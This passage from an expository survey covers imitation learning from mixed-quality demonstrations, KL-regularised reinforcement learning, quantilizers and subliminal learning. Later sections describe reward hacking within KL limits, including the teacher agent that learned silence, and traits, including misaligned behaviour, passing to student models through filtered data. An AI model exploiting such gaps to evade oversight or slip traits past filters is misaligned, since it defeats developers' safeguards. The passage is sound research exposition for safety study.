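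The proof uses two possible worlds in which the expert's runs look identical. With one choice of its constants, each step multiplies a sideways deviation by 1.5 + a in the first world and by −0.875 + a in the second, where a is the strength of the policy's steering response. The first world's expert uses a = −1.5 and the second's uses a = 0.875, which cancels any deviation in one step. But neither expert ever deviates, so a learner cannot tell from the recordings which response is right. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of a deviation by 1.1875 per step in both worlds, so it grows about 31-fold in 20 steps.

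A learner that never steered would be safe here, because the uncontrolled system links the sideways motion to a second direction, and this link makes both die away. Copying the part of the expert's behaviour that appears in the runs breaks the link. In simulations of a system built on this idea, random steering did better than every learned policy. Ordinary cloning got worse at the task while its error on held-out expert data fell.

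In the simulations, policies that choose a short sequence of actions at once, without observing the state in between (action chunking), avoided the exponential growth in error. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, also did better than plain cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning is enough if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, and that a learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. However, if the system is unstable without the expert's control and the state has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step whatever policy the learner returns.

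These worst cases don't show that an ordinary robot arm behaves this way. They do show that the expert's runs lack data on how the world responds away from the expert's path, and runs by less careful drivers may include that data.

### Cloning everything together

The simplest use of the mixed data is to add them to the expert data and clone the union. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, bound the resulting loss. If the expert produced a fraction η of all N runs, the expected shortfall is, apart from constants, at most

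(1 − η) × (expert's return − other drivers' return) + |S|H² log(N)/N

The second term is the usual error from limited data, and it now shrinks as the total number of runs grows. The first term does not shrink, because even with unlimited data the clone only matches the average return of the runs it copied, as long as they all start in the same way.

As a rough rule, the union helps when the other runs succeed more often than a clone of the expert runs alone. Suppose the expert always reaches the dock, and a clone of the five expert runs succeeds 40% of the time. If the other thousand runs succeed 70% of the time, a clone of the union also succeeds about 70% of the time. If they succeed only 20% of the time, a clone of the union does worse than a clone of the expert runs.

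The harm comes from bad actions in states that the expert also visits, where the learner may copy them instead of the expert's. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that bad actions elsewhere do no harm if the other drivers never enter the expert's states. Taken literally, this condition cannot hold at the first step, because all runs in their set-up draw their starting state from the same distribution. The condition is more plausible for runs recorded in a different part of the building from the expert's.

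The experiments used one expert run for each of four simulated walking and running bodies. In one test, the extra data came from the training history of an agent that soon reached expert level, and training on the expert run plus this data worked better than training on the expert run alone. In the other test, the extra data mixed clean expert-style runs with copies that had noise added to the actions in expert states, and training on the combined data worked worse than training on the single run.

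### Weighting samples by their resemblance to the expert

A natural repair is to give each recorded step a weight. Li, Xu and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish steps in the expert set from steps in the union. If c is the probability it gives to "expert", the weight is

w = c / (1 − c)

With an ideal classifier, w equals the step's share of the expert set divided by its share of the union. Weighting each step by w therefore makes the union's proportions match the expert set's.

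For the square in front of the stairwell, the expert set has 10 entries, and the driver goes round the stairwell in all of them. The other drivers add 90 entries, going round in 30 and straight on in 60.

| Action | Share of expert set | Share of union | c | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 100% | 40% | 0.714 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Go straight on | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

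A policy cloned from the union goes round 40% of the time, while policies cloned from the weighted union or from the 10 expert entries alone always do. The last two are expected to match, because Li, Xu and colleagues prove that weighting produces the same policy as discarding the mixed data if the classifier treats every state-action pair as unrelated to the others. Such a classifier gives a weight of zero to any good step that appears only in the mixed data.

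Any gain has to come from a classifier that generalises to places the expert never went. Suppose that beside the stairwell, one such place, the other drivers backed away 15 times and rolled over the edge 5 times. Suppose also that the classifier uses features such as whether the robot is turning away from the edge, and assigns c = 2/3 to backing away and c = 0.1 to rolling over. The weights are then 2 and 0.11, and the weighted counts are 30 and 0.56. The clone backs away 98% of the time, compared with 75% without weights.

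The proof that weighting can beat training on the expert data alone makes a strong assumption about the mixture. Part of it must come from the expert's own policy, and a straight boundary in the classifier's features must separate those steps from all the others. The assumption fails if a good run and a bad run share even one step at the same moment. The proof also requires a condition on the margin between the two groups, which the paper acknowledges is hard to check in practice.

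Still, the weighting method did best in both of these experiments, while two earlier weighting methods, DemoDICE and DWBC, each did well in only one. Its performance depended heavily on a penalty that stops the classifier's output from changing abruptly between similar inputs, which fits the theory.

### Judging an action by where it leads

Backing away from the stairwell is useful because it returns the robot to the expert's route, even though it may look nothing like anything the expert did. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) select data by whether it leads to states like the expert's. Their method, ILID, trains a classifier on states alone. Whenever a run in the mixed dataset reaches a state that looks like one of the expert's, ILID keeps up to K of the steps that led there.

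Some of the kept steps start in expert states but take a different action from the expert's. ILID ignores these steps. It follows the expert in states the expert data cover and uses the kept steps only in other states. When the experimenters removed this rule, training became unstable and ineffective.

The supporting theory covers a deterministic world with an optimal expert, and extra data that lead in one step from a starting state to a state where some expert run began. The expected shortfall is then at most

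|S|H / (e(n + m)) + (δ + 1) × √(|S| / (en))

Here n is the number of expert runs, m is the number of extra steps, e is about 2.718 and δ is the largest difference in the expert's return between starting states. With 100 states, 1,000 steps per run, 1,000 expert runs, a million extra steps and δ = 5, the limit is about 1.2 out of a possible 1,000, compared with about 37 without the extra data. Task length now appears only in the term that the extra data can shrink, although δ may itself be large in a long task.

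Yue and colleagues tested ILID on 21 simulated tasks, using 1 to 25 expert runs and 1,000 low-quality runs per task. The scores below are on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level. "Weighted" is the method of Li, Xu and colleagues.

| Task | Expert runs only | Union | Weighted | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | −15.6 | 31.4 | 27.1 | 62.7 |
| Hopper | 16.7 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
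| Hand twirling a pen | 40.0 | 2.8 | 31.8 | 75.1 |
| Medium maze | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 64.6 |
| Arm lifting a cube, from images | 48.5 | 28.9 | 56.9 | 90.4 |

ILID scored highest on every task except the hopper, where DWBC led with 78.3. Each score is an average over only three training runs, but most of the gaps are far larger than the variation between training runs. For the walker and the hopper, the 1,000 extra runs came from a random policy, so probably no complete run was worth copying, and it was enough for the mixture to contain useful pieces of runs.

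Those pieces must lead to states that the expert also visited, which Yue and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. If only a skilled driver can reach the far side of the stairwell, no novice's run will reach an expert state there. ILID also counts the last K steps before a driver crosses the expert's route as good, even if the driver was wandering.

### Learning the dynamics from everyone and the goal from the expert

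Suboptimal demonstrations show how actions change a robot's state just as well as expert ones do. *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data* (Park and Yang, 2022) therefore uses the mixed data to train a model that predicts the next state, then trains the policy in this model. A second network learns to distinguish the states the policy visits from those in the expert demonstrations, and the policy learns to visit states the network can't easily tell from the expert's. The policy also learns to copy the expert's recorded actions directly.

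With discount factor γ, their limit on the shortfall is

1/(1 − γ) × [2 × state-sampling error + action-sampling error + 2C × model error/(1 − γ)]

The two sampling errors shrink with more expert samples, and the model error shrinks with more mixed data. In plain cloning, the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which plays the role of H², multiplies the error in copying the expert. Here it multiplies the model error instead. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100. A state-sampling error of 0.01 then adds at most 2 to the shortfall, while a model error of 0.0001 adds 10 if C = 5.

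C is a stricter version of the concentrability coefficient. It compares the mixed data with every policy the learner might choose, not only the optimal one. The expert set no longer has to show recoveries, but the other data have to cover far more than the expert's route. A model trained on runs that never went near the stairwell might predict that a robot can roll across it, and a policy trained in this model will learn to take that shortcut.

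In practice, Park and Yang use pessimism. They train several models and penalise states where the predictions are uncertain, which discourages the policy from visiting them. This limits the harm when the policy strays from the expert's route, but it cannot help if the model is wrong along the route itself, so the mixed data must at least cover that route.

Their experiments used two extra datasets of a million steps each. One came from an agent that learned slowly and ended at about half the expert's return, and the other came from a random policy. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

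| Task and number of expert runs | Cloning | Model from slow learner's data | Model from random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Walker, 1 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Half-cheetah, 1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Half-cheetah, 3 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Half-cheetah, 30 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

According to the abstract, the method always outperforms cloning when expert data are scarce. It did so with the slow learner's data, but with the random data it did worse than cloning on the half-cheetah when there were three or more expert runs. A random policy covers little of what a good runner does, so the theory would predict some failures like this.

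Coverage also affects where practice runs should start. With three expert demonstrations, the hopper scored 0.78 when practice runs started from states in the mixed data and 0.21 when they started from the task's own starting states.

### Examples of what to avoid

Sometimes the small labelled set consists of bad examples. Records of crashes and traffic offences, for instance, provide examples of bad driving without anyone having to demonstrate good driving. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts from 50 runs that achieve a high return but break safety limits, plus 200 unlabelled runs. Some of the unlabelled runs are just as unsafe, and the others achieve a high return safely. The learner receives no rewards or safety costs.

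No single unlabelled run is known to be safe, so SafeMIL compares groups of runs. If a fraction α of the unlabelled runs is safe, a random group of K runs contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. With α = 10%, this probability is 81% for a group of 16 and 99.9% for a group of 64. SafeMIL trains a network to estimate the risk of each step, so that the average total risk per run is higher in groups from the unsafe set than in groups from the unlabelled set. It then clones the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high estimated total risk.

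The accompanying theorem assumes that all the unsafe runs have similar costs. This matters because in a group of 64 with α = 10%, only about six runs are safe, and they lower the group's average cost by at most about a tenth. Ordinary variation among the unsafe runs could hide a difference of that size.

Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL's median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's on six simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards. SafeMIL was clearly safer on the three speed-limit tasks and one of the navigation tasks. On another navigation task, a method that learned from pairwise comparisons between runs was safer. The experimenters made safe and unsafe runs easier to tell apart than they might be elsewhere, because they drew the safe runs from the quarter of a larger dataset with the lowest safety costs and the unsafe runs from the quarter with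 the highest.

Real drivers fill the range in between. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows for this by assuming only that the unlabelled runs all achieve a high return and are safer on average than the runs to avoid. It also learns a cost for each step by comparing the two sets, but then estimates the long-run cost of each action, so it can penalise an early step that leads to trouble later. The final policy imitates the unlabelled runs as closely as it can while keeping its expected long-run cost below a limit.

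Staying close to the unlabelled runs protects the return. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy's return falls below that of the runs by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the largest KL divergence, in any state, between that policy and the one that produced the runs. They report that OSIL outperformed the best competing method by nearly 2.8 times, averaged over speed-limit and navigation tasks. The competing methods and the data differ between the two papers, so this figure does not show that OSIL is less effective than SafeMIL.

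Both methods depend on the drivers in the unlabelled data being good at the task. A robot that sits by the west door all day breaks no safety limit, and its log looks nothing like a crash, so either method would probably treat that log as an example of safe driving. Examples of what to avoid cannot correct this, because they don't show that the robot should reach the dock.

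## Reinforcement learning that starts from an imitated policy

The methods described so far turn recordings into a finished policy. Developers of language models, and increasingly of robots, instead use the imitated policy as a starting point. They clone demonstrations, let the clone act, and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward. This second stage makes rare actions far more important, because it can raise the frequency of an action from 1% to nearly 100%. If the clone never takes an action, training on the clone's own runs cannot reinforce it.

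The reward in the second stage is often imperfect, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the clone:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ clone)

The KL divergence here is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the clone's. Its unit is the nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises this objective:

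new probability ∝ clone's probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the clone takes one action with probability 0.01, and this action has a reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0. The action's new probability is 2.7% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. If the clone gives the action zero probability, its new probability is also zero at any β.

### Good actions that the clone drops

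Suppose a demonstrator takes a shortcut on 5% of visits to a certain square, and the log contains ten visits. The probability that none of them includes the shortcut is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If none does, a clone that copies the action frequencies in the log will never take the shortcut.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, call the missing property demonstrator action coverage. A policy has it with parameter γ if, in every state, it takes each action at least γ times as often as the demonstrator does. At γ = 0.1, the policy needs at most about ten times as many tries as the demonstrator to produce one of the demonstrator's actions. They prove that in some tasks, if the log has fewer than 1/(20ε) runs, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy limited to the clone's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's return. For ε = 0.001, the threshold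 is 50 runs.

Adding random actions everywhere restores coverage, but it also adds mistakes where the right action is already clear from the demonstrations. To keep the cloned policy's performance guarantee, the noise has to shrink almost in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so the more demonstrations there are, the longer it takes to sample an action missing from them.

Posterior behavioural cloning adds noise only where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. It averages over all the policies the demonstrator might have had, weighted by how well each explains the log. If every policy is equally plausible beforehand and the learner keeps a table of states, the average in a visited state is

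probability = (times recorded + 1) / (visits + number of actions)

With four actions and ten visits, an action missing from the log gets a probability of 1/14, or 7.1%. After 1,000 visits it gets only 0.1%. The theoretical version mixes a small share of this averaged policy into the ordinary clone. The mixture keeps the clone's guarantee, apart from a constant factor, and its γ for rare actions is roughly 1/(A + H), where A is the number of actions and H is the length of the task. No method with the same guarantee can achieve a γ much better than 1/A.

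For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues train many networks on resampled copies of the demonstrations. They then train the policy on the recorded actions plus noise, adding more noise where the networks' outputs differ more. In the practice stage, they use 2,000 runs to train another network to estimate the value of each action. The robot then samples several actions from its policy and takes the one with the highest estimate. The table gives success rates before and after practice.

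| Simulated tasks | Clone, before | Posterior, before | Clone, after | Clone with uniform noise, after | Posterior, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kitchen tasks (Libero) | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |
| Lift a cube | 71.0% | 69.7% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Move a can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Fit a nut on a rod | 17.9% | 18.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |

The gain is large on the kitchen tasks and within the margin of error on the nut task. On a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations and 100 practice runs, the cloned policy's successes at putting toy corn in a pot rose from 3 to 5 out of 20, and the posterior policy's rose from 7 to 13. The samples are small, but the direction agrees with the simulations.

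In a further test on the cube task, the success rate was 82.7% when the clone made the practice runs and the posterior policy supplied the actions to choose from afterwards, and 29.4% with the roles reversed. So on this task the posterior policy helped by offering better actions to choose from rather than by making practice more informative. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the method also helps language models.

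### Coverage when people compare answers

Language-model developers often have only records of which of two answers a person preferred, not a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on these choices. They then optimise the policy to score highly under the reward model, sampling new answers and penalising KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the recorded pairs, without a reward model or new samples. It raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, comparing each with its probability under the reference policy.

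*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs broader data coverage than RLHF. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people like A and B equally. One trained policy keeps these probabilities, and another gives A and B 1% each and C 98%. Both have the same DPO loss, because no recorded pair contains C and the loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. RLHF samples from the policy it is training, so it would sample C from the second policy and apply an unlimited penalty, because the reference never gives C.

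In both methods, the loss in the penalised objective is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference's answers (for DPO, the reward implied by its policy) and C is the largest ratio of a policy's probability for an answer to the reference's. For DPO, this ratio has to be bounded for every policy the learner might choose, while for RLHF it is enough to bound it for policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β of the reference, where R is the largest reward the reward model can give. A real language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the ratio is always finite, but it can be very large for answers too rare to appear in any pair.

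Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, a hybrid method that combines DPO with a KL penalty on freshly sampled answers. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49 nats, against 69 for DPO. HyPO's win rate was still below published results for full RLHF, so the extra penalty closes only part of the gap between DPO and RLHF.

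Data that cover the optimal policy are enough for pessimistic offline methods. Song and colleagues conjecture that such data are not enough for RLHF, because a policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference and still make some answers exponentially more likely than the reference does.

### What a KL limit allows

A KL limit may prevent very little, as the example of the corridor driver who steers over the edge 1% of the time shows. A policy that always goes over at the first square, and otherwise copies the driver, has a KL divergence from the driver's policy of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, for the whole run. If a wrong reward is higher for the fall by more than 4.6β, this policy scores better than the driver's on the penalised objective.

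The KL divergence weights each logarithm by the new policy's own probability, so making a very unlikely action fairly common is cheap. A cap on the probability ratio behaves differently:

| Clone's probability of a bad action | Highest probability under a KL limit of 4.61 nats | Highest probability under a ratio cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 38% | 0.001% |
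| 1 in a billion billion | 12% | 1 in 100 million billion |

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which enforces such a cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of a program that is instructed to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the base distribution is the demonstrators' actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the best tenth of them. At q = 1 it imitates the demonstrators, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to maximising expected reward over the actions they take.

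Its probability for any action is at most 1/q times the base probability. For any cost that is never negative, whether or not the designer thought of it, this gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If one demonstrated action in 10,000 does 1,000 units of damage, the expected damage per action is 0.1 for the demonstrators and at most 1 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A maximiser would do 1,000 units of damage every time if that action had the highest reward.

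In a task with many steps, a cap on single actions can be much weaker than the same cap on whole runs. Suppose harm requires a particular sequence of ten actions, each of which the demonstrator takes a tenth of the time. The demonstrator then produces the sequence once in ten billion runs. A cap of 10 on whole runs limits the learner to producing the sequence once in a billion runs, but a cap of 10 on each action lets the learner produce it every time.

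In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) finds that a quantilizer's guarantee covers harms the stated reward leaves out, but can fail when the reward also leaves out some benefits. Suppose the stated reward for delivery drivers is speed. Half the recorded runs are careful and worth +1 beyond their speed, and half are careless and worth −1, so the unstated part averages zero. If the careless runs are the fastest, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 copies only those and scores −1 on the unstated part. If unstated benefits can be arbitrarily large, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

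Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards, building them by cloning the runs that scored highest on the flawed reward, as in filtered cloning. In one game, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learning in all three games. They did clearly better than plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too broad. The pinball game, where imitation did better, was the only one where the theory gave a guarantee.

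### When the reference is a learned copy

Any finite KL limit or ratio cap rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy. This would prevent terrible actions if the reference were a demonstrator who never takes them, but developers only have an imitation of the demonstrator. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitation does not guarantee staying close to the demonstrator.

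Training an imitator makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives high probability to what the demonstrator does, but it may also give some probability to things the demonstrator never does. Suppose the driver never steers over the edge, but the imitator does so 1% of the time. KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A policy that always steers over the edge has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator and an infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator.

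An imitator that reasons well about its uncertainty has this problem by design. The posterior formula above gives a probability of 7.1% to an action that was not recorded in ten visits, whether the demonstrator would take it one time in twenty or never. This keeps good rare actions available for further training, but a policy that always takes a forbidden action then has a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 14, or 2.6 nats.

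The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every program that could explain the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose the demonstrator is a driver, and a red warning light never came on during the demonstrations. For every program that describes the driver, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the light comes on and then does whatever maximises reward. Both predict every recorded action equally well, so the data cannot change their relative weights.

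If the addition takes Δ bits to write, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. A policy that maximises reward after the light comes on therefore adds at most Δ bits of KL divergence. For Δ = 20, the limit is about 14 nats over the rest of the agent's lifetime, however long that is. The addition has to specify the reward, the triggering event, a search for good actions and how close to optimal they must be, all of which may be short.

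More demonstrations help very little. They only raise the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a policy with near-maximal reward exists within the limit, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is likely when the reward is wrong and the agent is very capable. The idealised imitator is also impossible to compute.

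They do not recommend replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance. A limit of 0.1 on total variation distance would let a policy give 10% probability to an action that the reference never takes, even if the reference copied the demonstrator perfectly.

### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether a real model has a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. A reinforcement learning agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another network. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the researchers built the agent so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit over the conversation's 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

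With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used most of its budget in the same way but could not make the conversation completely silent.

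Reinforcement learning made the teacher worse even within a fairly tight limit. GPT-3.5 judged pairs of transcripts and preferred plain Mixtral's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers in the training data would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They infer that the agent had moved further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it.

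With the same total KL budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only the per-token figure could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour. However, the experiment tests only part of the argument. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence earned a high reward but is simple for other reasons.

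### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, based on earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. This policy keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

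Suppose two explanations of the driver remain when the red light comes on. Under one, the driver always rolls forward. Under the other, the driver rolls forward 90% of the time and goes over the edge 10% of the time. The pessimistic imitator rolls forward with probability 0.9, asks for help with probability 0.1 and never goes over the edge. An imitator that averaged the two explanations with equal weight would go over the edge 5% of the time, so a policy that always went over would have a KL divergence of 3 nats from it. That policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, while a policy that always rolls forward has a divergence of only 0.1 nats from the pessimistic imitator.

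If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the demonstrator. If the imitator considered the true explanation at the start, the designer can make the probability that it always stays in the set as high as desired. Raising this probability requires keeping less likely explanations in the set, which leads to more requests for help.

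Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time steps, is finite. Requests therefore become rare, but their total number may be large. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this bound and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiment with it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of explanations, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also loses the benefit of posterior cloning. If the demonstrator never takes the shortcut under one plausible explanation, the imitator gives the shortcut zero probability, and only a request for help can change that.

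### Later proposals and tests

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, suggests applying the KL penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. In a transcript where a teacher ignores a student, each token might be probable even though a summary of the transcript is improbable. The commenter notes that someone would have to test whether summaries of bad transcripts really have low probability.

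*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead of the reference policy. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained with a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty. This suggests that a KL penalty partly compensates for a reward model that overestimates unfamiliar answers, though the paper does not test the theorem about learned imitators.

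*ARMOR* (2026) reports a different weakness in experiments on a seven-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. The researchers trained the model until just before its performance began to fall, then continued with a KL penalty towards that best version, the reference. The penalty was not enough to keep training stable while the model improved. They note that this form of KL divergence penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference, but not the loss of good answers that the reference used to give. A policy can lose answers that made up half of the reference's probability while its KL divergence from the reference rises to only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A KL limit can therefore let further training discard good rare actions even when the clone preserved them.

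## Language models trained on filtered outputs and on wrong solutions

Developers often train one language model on demonstrations written by another, a practice called distillation. They filter the text first, usually keeping solutions that reach the right answer and dropping anything that looks harmful, on the assumption that good text produces a good model. Since 2025, experimenters have found exceptions. Some models picked up bad habits from text that had passed the filter, and others improved after training on solutions that were all wrong.

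### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes text unrelated to the trait, and a student model trained on this text acquires the trait. Their experiments covered animal preferences and misaligned behaviour, passed on through lists of numbers, code and written reasoning.

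*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) is the main replication. The experimenters tell the teacher, in a hidden instruction, that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter rejects any reply that contains anything else. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction, and it trains on 10,000 of these lists. A control student trains on lists from a model that never received the instruction. The experimenters then ask both students to name their favourite animal.

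The effect reappeared in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, Gemma3-4B, but a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost none. The effect was larger for politicians than for animals. When the teacher's instruction concerned Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on the corresponding teacher's data. Preferences transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers.

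The two students differ only in their training data, so the lists must differ in some way, but the difference is hard to see. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists. Given one of each, it would pick out the teacher's list 53% of the time, which they treat as close to guessing.

The data could still carry the trait despite that figure, because a student sees thousands of lists. If the small difference is real and the classifier's scores are independent and roughly normal, adding up the scores over 1,000 lists from each source would identify the teacher's set about 99% of the time. A filter that judges one list at a time cannot combine evidence across lists, but training adds up small adjustments over the whole dataset.

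Ordinary prose can also carry the signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased existing text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept its meaning. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

### Why the student must resemble the teacher

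A learner with a separate table entry for every prompt could not acquire a preference this way, because training on number prompts would not change its entries for prompts about animals. A network uses the same weights for both, so training on one can change its output on the other. Cloud and colleagues gave a proof for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets that proof as a statement about the student's first small step.

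Suppose that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point. On the prompts in the data, this changes the teacher's outputs by JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one gradient step to match those outputs moves in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

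Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever Δ affects the training outputs at all.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows why the starting weights matter. Both weights start at zero, the model's number habit is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises v to 0.1, which also raises its number habit to 0.1. A student trained to copy only the number habit adjusts both weights equally and stops at u = v = 0.05, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. In a model with different starting weights, the number habit might respond to u − v instead. That student would stop at u = 0.05 and v = −0.05, with a weaker preference for owls than it had before training.

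The guarantee does not cover the many later steps of real training, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* points out. It also applies only to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the teachers in the replication had unchanged weights and an extra instruction.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that such an instruction acts largely by shifting the teacher's internal activity in one direction. The student acquired almost none of the trait when the experimenters removed that direction while the teacher wrote its data, but acquired it when they added the direction to a teacher with no instruction.

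*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher scrambles its instruction into the data almost as a random network would, and that only a student with the same internal structure can trace the pattern back to the instruction. This would explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. On this account, instructions about lions and tigers need not leave similar patterns. But Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, find that students sometimes come to prefer things related to the teacher's favourite, so the scrambling is probably incomplete.

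### Is the effect an artefact of the training method?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complicated it can be. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

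In their tests on Qwen, the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks, and the best rank differed between animals. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

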